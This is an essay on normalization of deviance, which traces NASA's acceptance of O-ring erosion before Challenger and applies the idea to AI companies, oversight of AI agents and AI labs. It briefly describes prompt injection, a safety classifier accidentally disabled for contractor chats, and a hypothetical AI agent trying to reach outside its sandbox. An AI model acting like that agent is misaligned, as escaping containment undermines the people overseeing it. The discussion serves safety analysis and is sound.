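# Normalization of deviance in organizations deploying AI systems

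## How NASA came to accept damaged O-rings before the Challenger launch

Normalization of deviance occurs when an organization comes to accept departures from its own standards because earlier ones did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to explain why NASA kept launching the space shuttle for years even though hot gas was burning the O-rings, rubber seals in its booster rockets. On January 28, 1986, one of those seals failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

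Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, called the Challenger launch a mistake that any organization could make, and she applied the lesson to crews who fight forest fires. The lesson may also apply to organizations that build or use AI systems. Their systems sometimes do things nobody intended, often without harm, and somebody then has to decide whether to continue. If these decisions gradually move accepted practice away from an earlier standard, the result is drift. Whether AI companies are drifting in Vaughan's sense depends on what she claimed about NASA. She ended up rejecting the popular account of Challenger, in which managers gambled with lives to keep a schedule.

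### What the seals had to do

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol built them under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and at every joint the lip of one segment fit into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, ran around the joint to keep the burning gas inside. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, traced the loss of Challenger to the joint between the two lower segments of the right booster.

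Heat-resistant putty filled the space between the segments on the inner side of the rings. At ignition, rising pressure was supposed to push the putty outward, compressing the air ahead of it until the air pressed the primary ring into the gap and closed it. The secondary ring was there in case the primary failed. According to the Presidential Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn away part of them.

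That expectation was the baseline, the standard against which people judge the next anomaly. An anomaly is an observed result or behaviour that the baseline did not allow or predict. Under the original baseline, any O-ring erosion, however shallow, was an anomaly.

### The joint opens: 1977 to 1981

In September 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The case was strong enough, but instruments at the joint showed the two metal parts bending away from each other, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that pressure would close the gap. Engineers called this joint rotation. A Thiokol supervisor later put the opening at up to 52 thousandths of an inch.

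Thiokol's engineers doubted that this mattered much and scheduled no tests to find out. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed. In October 1977 he called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", and in January 1978 and January 1979 he wrote memos objecting to the joint, both under his branch chief's signature. The 1978 memo warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

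In November 1980 NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R. The "1" meant that its failure could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew, and the "R" meant that it had a backup. But NASA admitted in the same entry that, once pressure passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum, nobody knew whether the secondary O-ring would seal if the primary failed.

After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inch. On boosters recovered from later flights, they found no deeper erosion of a primary ring in a joint between segments. Before every launch, NASA held a flight readiness review in four tiers, which began with the contractors and moved up to the project offices at centres such as Marshall, then the shuttle program office in Houston, then headquarters. Nobody raised the erosion at any tier of the review for the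 third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

### One seal on paper, two in practice

By the summer of 1982, further tests had convinced Marshall's managers that Ray was right about the secondary ring. On December 17, Marshall changed the joint's rating from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, which meant that it had no backup and that its failure would destroy the vehicle and kill the crew.

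NASA required systems to be able to survive one failure and still end the mission safely. A joint with only one dependable seal did not meet this requirement, so the program needed a waiver, a recorded permission to proceed without meeting a rule. Michael Weeks, a headquarters official, signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two other officials told Commission interviewers that NASA approved the waiver so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied any connection between the waiver and the flight.

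After the joint was reclassified as having only one seal, the people approving flights still counted on the secondary ring as a backup. Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the shuttle program, testified that when he approved the waiver, he assumed the secondary ring would work unless manufacturing tolerances happened to add up badly. Marshall's booster managers thought the same.

### How much erosion was acceptable

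A shuttle flight in February 1984 eroded two primary O-rings, one in each booster. This time Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers believed that gas was shooting through small holes in the putty and striking the ring as a jet. They calculated that such a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch, and in a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had held at 3,000 pounds per square inch. Marshall therefore recorded that no remedial action was needed and that the erosion was no obstacle to future launches. On March 30, 1984, the headquarters-level review approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur.

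The permitted damage had risen from none to 0.090 inch, based on a calculation and a test result that differed by only 0.005 inch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, later claimed a margin of two and a half. He divided the deepest cut that a ring had survived in testing (0.125 inch) by the deepest erosion seen between the segments (0.053 inch). A Commission questioner pointed out that the flight reviews had relied on the earlier calculation and test result, which left a margin of about 5 percent.

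The test used to check the seals was making the damage more common. Technicians pumped air between the two rings, and higher pressure blew more holes in the putty. Before January 1984, only one of the first nine flights had shown a problem at a joint between segments. After Marshall raised the test pressure at those joints to 200 pounds per square inch, over half of the missions did. At the nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent as the test pressure increased in two steps. Both organizations understood the link, but they kept the higher pressure because at lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing.

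### Cold weather and the launch constraint

The shuttle launched on January 24, 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest of any flight so far. Gas got past primary rings in both boosters (engineers called this blow-by), and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, said the grease between the rings was as black as coal.

Thiokol concluded in its February analysis that cold had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way. It also judged that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". Mulloy raised the temperature concern with the Shuttle Projects Office in an 18-page briefing. By the headquarters-level review on February 21, the briefing had shrunk to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

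Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it still had not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes.

Worse damage turned up in June, when Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from a flight of April 29. The primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring had held but had eroded by 0.032 inch. Marshall responded by formally listing the problem as a launch constraint. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint stood until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for Challenger and for six consecutive flights before it.

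Mulloy told the Commission that he took a launch constraint to mean that the project must show at each review that the latest damage lay within its experience. Sally Ride, the astronaut who sat on the Commission, asked why a failed prediction at the nozzle had not cast doubt on the same kind of prediction for the joints between segments. Mulloy answered that the project had blamed the low pressure of that nozzle's leak test, which had let a bad ring pass. The project tested later nozzles at a higher pressure, which it already used for the joints between segments. The argument had merit, but this was at least the third time since early 1984 that somebody had found a reason why the newest damage need not stop the next flight.

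Boisjoly was no longer persuaded, and on July 31, 1985 he wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that the same failure in a joint between segments could cost lives. A briefing at NASA headquarters on August 19 covered the whole history of erosion. It recommended faster work on a solution and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system, although the repair was far from finished. When Rogers asked the engineer who had drafted the request why he had done so, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on January 23, 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy testified that the entry was an error.

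### The teleconference

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall into the low twenties overnight. At 8:45 that evening, they joined a teleconference with Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight.

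The Presidential Commission reconstructed what followed from testimony. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled", though he added that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy disputed the reading of the data and protested that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. Somebody pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also shown blow-by. When the others asked Boisjoly to put a number on his concern, he could not. (The managers compared only the flights with damage, and the pattern with temperature shows up once the undamaged flights go in too.)

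Thiokol asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting until, by Boisjoly's account, nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation against launching. When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one spoke. The launch director, the head of the shuttle program and the top official for space flight all testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objection.

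Challenger lifted off the next morning. The Presidential Commission listed the joint temperature as 31°F, while Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* gives 36°F as the temperature at liftoff.

### The cycle Vaughan saw in these decisions

By "normalize", Vaughan means that the people who assessed the boosters first took a piece of evidence as a sign of danger and then, after analysis, officially reinterpreted it as acceptable. In her history of the joint, five steps repeat: a signal of danger, an official acknowledgement of it, a review of the evidence, a decision to accept the risk, and a launch.

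The events of early 1984 make a clean example. The eroded rings were the signal, and Thiokol's problem report was the acknowledgement. The engineers reviewed the evidence with their calculation and their laboratory result, headquarters accepted the risk on March 30, and the shuttle flew on April 6. It came back with another eroded ring, but by then erosion was something the baseline allowed. Each pass through the cycle left the next group of reviewers with a looser standard to start from:

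| Signal | Ground for accepting it | Baseline afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1982: the secondary ring may not seal | It should work except with the worst tolerances | One dependable seal is enough |
| February 1984: two eroded rings on one flight | Calculated limit of 0.090 inch; a ring seals with 0.095 | Limited erosion is normal |
| January 1985: gas passes primary rings and heats a secondary | Similar to earlier damage; short exposure; a second ring | Some blow-by is normal |
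| June 1985: a primary ring never sealed | A weak leak test let a bad ring through | Fly under a constraint, and waive it each time |
| January 1986: forecast far below 53°F | Inconclusive data; the secondary ring is in position | None: Challenger is lost |

The first O-ring erosion, in 1981, fits the scheme less well because the damage never reached the flight readiness review, so no senior reviewer considered it and signed off. Vaughan regards the first acceptance of damage as the critical decision because it set the precedent for everything after it. That precedent seems to have formed partly by omission, so an outsider looking only for signed decisions would have missed it.

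Vaughan argues that the warning signs did not cause more alarm because they looked different at the time than they do in hindsight. Some were mixed, with a damaged ring followed by a repair and then several clean flights. Others were weak, such as the cold of January 1985, which engineers thought was freak Florida weather that would not return soon. By mid-1985, erosion occurred so regularly that it had become routine, and people on the project took this regularity as confirmation that they understood the joint.

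### Three causes

In *System Effects*, a chapter written after the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, Vaughan sets out three causes that worked together.

One factor was the culture of the work group, the engineers and managers who assessed the boosters. They expected problems because the shuttle was a new kind of machine and returned from every mission with something out of order, so an anomaly did not stand out. Once the group had analysed a problem and the shuttle had flown safely, its members believed the joint was sound, and each safe landing strengthened that belief.

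Another cause was production pressure, meaning pressure from schedules, budgets or competitors that makes it hard to stop. NASA had promoted the shuttle to Congress as a sort of bus that would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites, and after four flights it declared the vehicle operational. According to Vaughan, NASA did stop flying for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but the schedule left no room for the slow investigation of ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. She explains that the agency's technical tradition made this worse because engineers had to support their concerns with numbers. While the numbers supported flying, engineers could not interrupt the schedule to find out why the joint behaved as it did, and formal reviews gave no weight to an engineer's hunch.

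The remaining cause is structural secrecy, Vaughan's term for the way division of labour and hierarchy keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. Top administrators knew that erosion happened, but they relied on the project group to judge how serious it was, and the group sent them its conclusions. The reduction of 18 pages to one in February 1985 fits this description. NASA's internal safety staff could not correct the administrators' understanding because they depended for funding and authority on the agency they were checking and could not run their own tests.

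### Mistake or misconduct

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position and recommended the launch at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission's view that the managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

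Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that she had been looking for a case of organizational rule-breaking and that NASA appeared to be one. She then checked the three most controversial apparent violations against NASA's procedures. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as finding that they were "completely in accordance with NASA rules". The commissioners had taken "waive" to mean recklessly setting requirements aside, but a waiver was a formal procedure with forms and signatures.

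Vaughan also points out that the engineers who protested on January 27 had themselves recommended flying in the preceding years. Some engineers favoured the launch that night, she says, but only the opponents had to testify. Managers who privately believed the morning launch was unsafe could also have used an afternoon launch window, when the forecast was 40 to 50°F. This last point is strong evidence against a knowing gamble, though it doesn't rule out carelessness.

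Boisjoly and Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, emphasized how managers behaved that evening. Boisjoly testified to the Presidential Commission that the engineers had to prove the launch unsafe, whereas a normal review required those in favor of launching to prove it safe. Lund, who changed his vote, agreed that the roles had switched and said he should have noticed. Boisjoly did not dispute the managers' right to decide, but he insisted that no engineer in the room had spoken in favor of launching. McDonald had asked beforehand that engineers, not program managers, make the decision. During the break, he told the NASA officials that he could not see how they could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. He added that he would not want to defend such a launch before a board of inquiry. Mulloy replied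 that the limit applied to the propellant, which was warm enough.

Vaughan's account is convincing for the years up to 1985, when engineers and managers together argued for each acceptance and wrote it down. It is less convincing for the period just before the launch. She holds that managers obeyed every launch-decision rule, but the Presidential Commission found that Marshall had not reported launch constraints to the program office in Houston, as NASA's problem-reporting requirements obliged it to do. Her account also depends on whether the questioning on January 27 was ordinary. Hardy testified that it resembled many earlier reviews, and Vaughan treats it as the usual rules applied where they did not fit. If Boisjoly and Lund were right that the burden of proof had been reversed, the managers departed from custom that night. Years of drift could have made a terrible decision look routine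 without anyone acting in bad faith, and the people in charge could still be at fault for handling a direct warning badly.

### Four terms for the AI case

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending payments, instead of only producing text. Automatic approval is a setting that lets an agent act without a person confirming each action. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching outside systems.

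A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, either because a safeguard worked or because of luck. The nozzle joint failure of April 1985 was a near miss because the primary O-ring failed but the secondary held. If an AI agent tries to reach an outside computer and its sandbox stops it, that is a near miss of the same kind. If a flaw in the sandbox lets the agent through and it happens to do no damage, that is also a near miss, but only luck prevented harm.

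## How to tell normalization of deviance from other kinds of failure

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger argued that companies using AI were repeating NASA's mistake. He wrote that language models do not reliably follow instructions, especially when an attacker is interfering, yet companies let the models' output trigger consequential actions. This usually goes well, so the companies relax their precautions or drop human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

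The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, endorsed the argument and connected it to his worry about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. He doubted that anyone would care about the problem until such an attack did real economic harm and made headlines. Writers had applied the idea of normalization of deviance to software long before the current AI systems. Luu (2015), in *Normalization of deviance*, used anecdotes from his career to argue that software companies routinely overlook problems and tolerate poor practices.

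Rehberger wrote about companies that sell or use AI tools. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader claim about the laboratories that build the models. It argues that four mechanisms from research on organizational disasters now operate in these laboratories at once.

### Four mechanisms in the AI laboratories

The first mechanism is production pressure. A handful of companies are competing for customers, and the United States and China are competing for the lead in AI, so a safety evaluation that might delay a release becomes an obstacle. Barkett and colleagues say that the burden of proof has shifted to the people arguing for caution, which is what Boisjoly said happened the night before the Challenger launch. But three of the four works they cite for this shift appeared between 2014 and 2018, so those three can hardly describe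 how the laboratories decide on releases today.

False assurance from past success comes closest to Vaughan's own argument. When a model passes its tests and causes no incident after release, the laboratory takes this as confirmation that the model and the tests are good. Each uneventful release makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next, more capable model. But the tests can miss dangerous behaviour that their designers never thought to look for.

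Structural secrecy arises because safety teams, product teams and executives have different information and different incentives. Red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, may document a problem without any power over the release. As evidence, Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their company had put products first.

Not every such resignation is evidence of secrecy. Jan Leike, whose departure from OpenAI they list, was an executive there, so he was at least in a position to tell the people in charge about his concerns, even if he lost the argument.

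The remaining mechanism is weak independent oversight. The laboratories write, carry out and enforce the safety policies that are supposed to constrain their own releases. Barkett and colleagues compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing employees did much of the certification work that the American aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. The comparison is fair, but it concerns only who checks the work, and a laboratory that checks its own work could still hold to its standards.

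All four mechanisms likewise make drift more likely without showing that it has happened. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that "consistency is not proof". Resignations and rewritten safety policies could also occur at a company that is learning under difficult conditions, so Barkett and colleagues suggest studying the direction of policy revisions to distinguish learning from drift. They grant that AI developers know far more about these dangers than NASA did, but doubt that awareness helps while the structures stay the same.

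They are too pessimistic in saying that the full evidence for normalization exists only after the disaster. At NASA, the problem report, the signed waiver and the launch constraint all existed before January 1986. An outsider with access to those papers could have seen the standard changing without knowing the outcome.

### What 33 studies of other industries found

Barkett and colleagues also rely on evidence from outside AI. They say a review of 33 studies found these dynamics consistently in every industry it covered. That review, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023), supports a weaker claim.

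Sedlar and colleagues searched four databases in February 2021 for papers on normalization of deviance in high-risk industries, excluding those only about the space shuttle. Of the 33 papers they kept, 14 concerned healthcare and 9 concerned energy and process industries such as oil refining. The other 10 covered aviation, rail, firefighting, food processing and industry in general. Many of the examples are easy to recognize, such as some clinicians disconnecting monitors before a patient had fully woken from anaesthesia, to free the operating room sooner, and some firefighters skipping safety checks before entering damaged buildings.

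The review groups the papers' discussions into seven themes, including production pressure, leadership, culture and a lack of negative consequences. Production pressure came up in 11 of the 14 healthcare papers. Growing used to risk came up in 8 of the 9 papers on energy and process industries but in only 3 of the healthcare papers. These figures count papers that discuss a theme, so they don't measure how often organizations normalize deviance.

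The seven themes also don't match the four mechanisms very well. Production pressure and false assurance have clear counterparts. Structural secrecy resembles what the review calls a "silo effect", in which departments stop communicating and follow their own standards. Weak independent oversight is not one of the themes. The review includes only one paper on the nuclear industry and classes it as conceptual.

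The underlying studies are mostly weak as evidence. Sedlar and colleagues count 21 that used secondary data and 13 others, seven of them case studies, but these add up to one more than the total number of studies. One person coded all the material, and nobody scored the quality of the studies, because the usual scoring tools don't suit conceptual papers. The search terms also favoured authors who had already decided that the concept applied, so the review probably missed work by people who looked for normalization and found ordinary carelessness.

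A few of the papers collected new data. In one, researchers observed and interviewed people in the rail industry and reported that train drivers had gradually changed how they interpreted signals so that trains could move faster. This is good evidence that working practice can shift in the way the theory predicts. But the review gives no rate at which organizations under pressure drift, and it describes its model as "preliminary and untested". Whether a particular AI company is drifting depends on that company's decisions.

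### Five conditions

Vaughan's account implies five conditions that an investigator can check one at a time. "Normalization of deviance" is the right description only if all five hold.

| Condition | What would establish it | Counterpart at NASA |
|---|---|---|
| The organization already had a standard | A policy, design document or approval rule from before the event, or several people's matching accounts of the usual practice | NASA and Thiokol expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings |
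| Something breached the standard and somebody noticed | An incident ticket, an alert that someone opened, or a message from the time | Thiokol's problem report in early 1984 |
| Somebody with authority judged the breach acceptable | A signed exception, a ticket closed without a fix, or minutes of a release meeting | The headquarters-level review of March 30, 1984 |
| The harmless outcome carried that judgement | The reasons people gave at the time, with no new independent evidence behind them | Mulloy's view that a project need only show the latest damage lay within its experience |
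| The judgement became the baseline for the next decision | A later review that cites the earlier acceptance, or an alert threshold that someone raised to match it | Erosion stopped counting as an anomaly |

Suppose an online shop requires an employee to approve any refund above $100 that its AI agent proposes. One weekend a configuration error lets the agent pay 40 larger refunds without approval, and all 40 turn out to be correct. On Monday a manager reads the log, concludes that the approval step is unnecessary and raises the limit to $500. At the next review, the shop checks only refunds above $500. This shop meets all five conditions. If the manager had first tested the agent on several thousand past requests, including fraudulent ones, her reason for raising the limit would have been the test results rather than the harmless weekend.

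The hardest part is showing that people accepted a deviation because it had caused no harm so far, since they rarely give only one reason. An investigator can cross out every appeal to past success in the written justification and check whether the rest would still support the decision. Any new evidence has to be something that could have counted against continuing, and it has to cover the conditions the system will face next.

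If this condition is applied strictly, normalization is clear in the NASA case only in 1985, later than the first acceptance of damage, which Vaughan treats as critical. Thiokol's calculation and laboratory test of early 1984 were new evidence, even though the margin between their results was thin. By early 1985, the argument for accepting damage relied much more on its similarity to earlier damage.

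Testimony can help when the documents provide little evidence. Sedlar and colleagues quote a manager of the booster programme who said of erosion that "it was no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight". He added that the Challenger launch seemed to carry essentially the same risk as the flights before it. He comes close to admitting normalization, but he was speaking after the accident, when he had a decision to defend, so an email from 1985 with the same content would be stronger evidence.

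The first condition is especially hard to apply to AI. Barkett and colleagues note that a new technology has no mature standard, so whatever the industry does becomes the baseline. A company that has let an agent send payments without approval from the start may be reckless, but it has not departed from any standard of its own. Vaughan measured NASA against its own expectations, whereas Rehberger measures companies against what experts know about unreliable models, and some of those companies probably never had a rule to relax. An older rule can serve as the standard, for example if a company requires two signatures for payments by employees and then exempts the agent.

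Laboratories with written risk thresholds are easier to examine. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Anthropic or another leading laboratory will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. He accepts that good evidence can justify a more lenient rule. His prediction is specific enough to be proved wrong, since a laboratory could honour the threshold even when doing so is against its interests.

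### Failures that look similar

Normalization is easiest to confuse with conscious risk-taking. Barkett and colleagues contrast it with the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers break a safety norm when they expect the benefits to outweigh the harms. The shop's manager might expect the agent to approve some fraudulent refunds but raise the limit anyway because she would save more on wages than the fraud would cost. She still sees the danger, whereas a manager who has normalized the breach thinks there is none. A spreadsheet of expected losses would be evidence of calculation. It would be stronger evidence than anything she said after a large fraud, when she would have a reason to claim she had sincerely believed the practice was safe. Calculation can also turn into normalization if nobody repeats the estimate and people rely on the lack of losses instead.

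The Boeing case that Barkett and colleagues use is hard to classify as normalization of deviance. Boeing installed software that could push the aircraft's nose down. During development, the company gave the software more authority and made it depend on a single sensor, and it assessed each change as acceptable. Competitive pressure plainly mattered. But Boeing made these decisions before the software had any record of harmless passenger flights, so it cannot have based them on such a record.

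One-off negligence breaks a standard without setting a precedent for changing it. For example, an employee at the shop forgets to switch the approval step back on after maintenance, the manager corrects the mistake, and the old limit applies again the next day.

Over-trust in automation can be limited to one person. After months of correct AI proposals, a clerk might approve every refund without reading it, while the written rule stays the same and no manager knows. Sedlar and colleagues describe similar habits among experienced pilots who had grown used to flying in bad weather, and their definition of normalization of deviance includes acceptance by an individual. Vaughan focused more narrowly on what a work group and its reviewers officially accepted. The distinction affects the remedy, because retraining the clerk will not restore a rule that managers have loosened. The clerk's habit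 becomes the organization's once a supervisor learns of it and lets it continue because the queue is moving faster.

Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents describes a different kind of failure. He argued that some accidents are unavoidable in very complex systems because the parts can interact in too many ways. The shop's agent, fraud filter and currency converter might each work as designed and still together pay out a huge sum, with no earlier warning sign for anyone to accept as normal. The usual example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which began when a relief valve stuck open and the operators' instruments gave contradictory readings. Barkett and colleagues add that operators there had long handled small anomalies through informal, unreported workarounds. Both explanations can be true, but the plant as an organization would meet the five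 conditions only if somebody in authority had known of the workarounds and accepted them.

Jens Rasmussen's idea of migration is the one closest to normalization of deviance, and Sedlar and colleagues treat his model as complementary to Vaughan's. Rasmussen held that organizations keep adapting their work to become more productive. This adaptation can move practice towards the boundary of safe operation without anyone noticing a breach or ruling on one. The shop might let its agent look up orders, then change addresses, then issue refunds, and each step could be within the rules. An investigator would find no signed exceptions and would have to compare this year's practice with last year's. If an employee then pointed out that the agent's powers had grown far beyond the original plan, and managers approved the result because nothing had gone wrong, migration would have become normalization.

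### A fault nobody noticed

A breach can also last for months without anyone accepting it, because nobody knows about it. Anthropic disclosed what seems to be such a case in a risk report on August 14, 2026. The company uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. The first models with this protection came out in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers screened none of the conversations on the platforms where people give feedback on its models.

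*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) gives the details from Anthropic's report. Roughly 50,000 people had this access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic wrote that a malicious person could probably have been hired by one of the vendors. A software flag intended only for internal use caused the failure by switching off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers never saw the affected conversations.

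Anthropic had a standard and the breach was serious, but according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not spotted the gap earlier. If so, this was an undetected fault rather than normalization of deviance. Anthropic's February 2026 risk rating was too favourable because the company did not know its filters were off, and nobody had reinterpreted a warning to reach it.

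Some caution is needed because somebody applied an internal flag to contractor traffic, or built the system that did. If an engineer knew that this removed the filters and thought it harmless, then part of the organization had accepted a breach that its leaders never heard about. The flag's change history and engineers' messages about it could settle whether this happened.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people had sent during the affected period. Constantin reports that the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic then raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low", whereas a company prone to normalization might have taken these numbers as proof that contractors didn't need the filters.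 The undetected fault would become the start of normalization if Anthropic later exempted contractors from the filters and cited those eleven quiet months as the reason.

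## Setting limits for AI errors and recording near misses

NASA's original standard for the O-rings allowed no erosion. A company that deploys an AI system can rarely be so strict, because it knows the system will make mistakes and has decided to accept some of them in exchange for the work saved.

That decision can be reasonable, but if the company has agreed only that some errors are normal, it has no basis for treating any particular error as an anomaly. The number of mistakes may rise from four one month to nine the next, or the errors may change from misspelled names to payments sent to the wrong people. In either case, a manager can truthfully say that nobody expected perfection. NASA did not treat limited O-ring erosion as normal until 1984, but a company can treat AI errors as normal from the first day it uses the system.

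A company can avoid this by writing down, before deployment, which errors it will tolerate. If it sets the limit after a harmless error, the people setting it already know what limit would allow work to continue. Thiokol calculated its limit of 0.090 inch after inspectors had found eroded rings and while the next flight was waiting. The calculation may have been honest, but a limit set before the first flight would have given less reason for suspicion.

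### A limit for an invoice agent

A hypothetical furniture maker uses an AI agent to pay 2,000 supplier invoices a month. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the purchase order and delivery record, and schedules an automatically approved payment for that afternoon's bank run. Before the money leaves, a separate program compares the destination account with the one on file for that supplier and holds the payment if they differ. Once a month, an employee picks 100 payments at random and checks them against the original paperwork.

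A usable limit for this agent might look like this:

| Part of the limit | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Type of error | Wrong recipient, wrong amount, duplicate payment |
| Severity | Serious if it could have cost more than $1,000; otherwise minor. An error of any other type is serious until someone has looked into it |
| Tolerated rate | No serious errors; up to 10 minor ones per 2,000 payments |
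| Permitted scope | Invoices up to $10,000 from suppliers already on file |
| Model version | The version and instructions that the company tested; any change requires a new test |
| Who may change the limit | The finance director, in writing, with reasons |

A single error rate would hide important differences in severity, although it would be much easier to write. If the company tolerated ten errors of any kind, ten payments of $9,000 to a fraudster would be within the limit, just as ten mistakes of a few cents would be. Severity here depends on what an error could have cost, because the actual cost is partly luck.

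A tolerated rate of zero means that a single serious error takes the agent off automatic approval until the finance director has decided what to do. Without a consequence like this, the limit has little effect. Marshall's launch constraint on the O-rings was supposed to hold up flights, but Mulloy waived it every time.

The company should also count every wrong payment the agent schedules, including those the account check stops. Otherwise, an agent that makes many errors would look accurate if the check caught most of them. The company also has to allow for undiscovered errors. The monthly sample covers a twentieth of the payments, so if the agent made exactly ten minor errors a month, employees would find, on average, one error in every two samples. An employee who finds two in one sample has some reason to check more payments.

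The limit should specify the agent's scope because harm can grow even if the error rate stays the same. If the company lets the agent pay invoices of up to $100,000, a misread amount can cost ten times as much as before. The limit should also specify the model version because the record of past payments covers only the old model's errors, and a new model may make different ones.

The remaining entry specifies who can loosen the other limits. Mulloy could waive the constraint on his own project. The furniture maker's finance director isn't neutral either, because she wants the savings, but she doesn't have to answer for a queue of unpaid invoices every afternoon.

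Some of these figures will turn out to be wrong. A company that has never used such an agent can only guess at a sensible limit for minor errors, and after several months it may have good evidence for a different one. The finance director can then change the limit, but she has to do so in writing, so an investigator can later see what the old limit was and why she changed it.

### Four wrong payments

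Suppose the agent makes four wrong payments in one month, and the company loses 36 cents in total.

A fraudster sends an invoice that copies a real supplier's layout but gives a different bank account. The agent accepts it and schedules a payment of $8,400. The account check finds the mismatch and holds the payment. This is the best of the four cases because a planned safeguard worked, and it would probably work again against the same trick. But once the agent had accepted the forgery, the check was the only barrier left. The nozzle joint of April 1985 was in the same position once its primary ring had failed. If the fraudster had first persuaded an employee to change the account on file, the check would have let the payment through.

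Later the agent reads an invoice for $900 as $9,000. The account check doesn't hold the payment because the account is correct, and the amount is within the agent's permitted scope. A clerk searching for another invoice from the same supplier happens to see the payment and cancels it shortly before the bank run. The incident shows that the company has no independent check on amounts and that the money would have gone out if she had been on holiday.

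In the third week, a supplier sends a $6,200 invoice by email and again by post, and the agent pays it twice. All of the furniture maker's safeguards fail, and it gets its money back only because the supplier's bookkeeper notices the second payment eight days later and is honest enough to return it. This is arguably the most worrying of the four errors, even though the ledger balances at the end of the month.

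The last error, which the employee finds in the monthly sample, is a payment of $312.40 on an invoice for $312.04. It counts as minor, and the limit allows ten of those, so the agent can keep running. How serious the error is depends on its cause. If the agent swapped two digits, the same fault could turn $1,900 into $9,100, and the difference was small only by luck. If a rounding rule caused the difference and can never shift a payment by more than a dollar, the company can fix the rule when convenient. Treating every such error as an emergency would create so much paperwork that the serious ones would be hard to spot.

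An employee now has to enter the four payments in a log, and each of them has an easy description that makes it sound like a success:

| Payment | Entry that hides the problem | Entry that keeps it visible |
|---|---|---|
| Forged invoice, $8,400 | Fraud attempt blocked | Agent accepted a forgery; the account check was the last barrier |
| $9,000 instead of $900 | Human oversight worked | No check on amounts; a clerk saw it by chance |
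| $6,200 paid twice | Duplicate refunded, no loss | Money left the company; no safeguard worked; the recipient returned it |
| 36 cents too much | Within tolerance | Minor error; agent swapped two digits, so the amount could have been larger |

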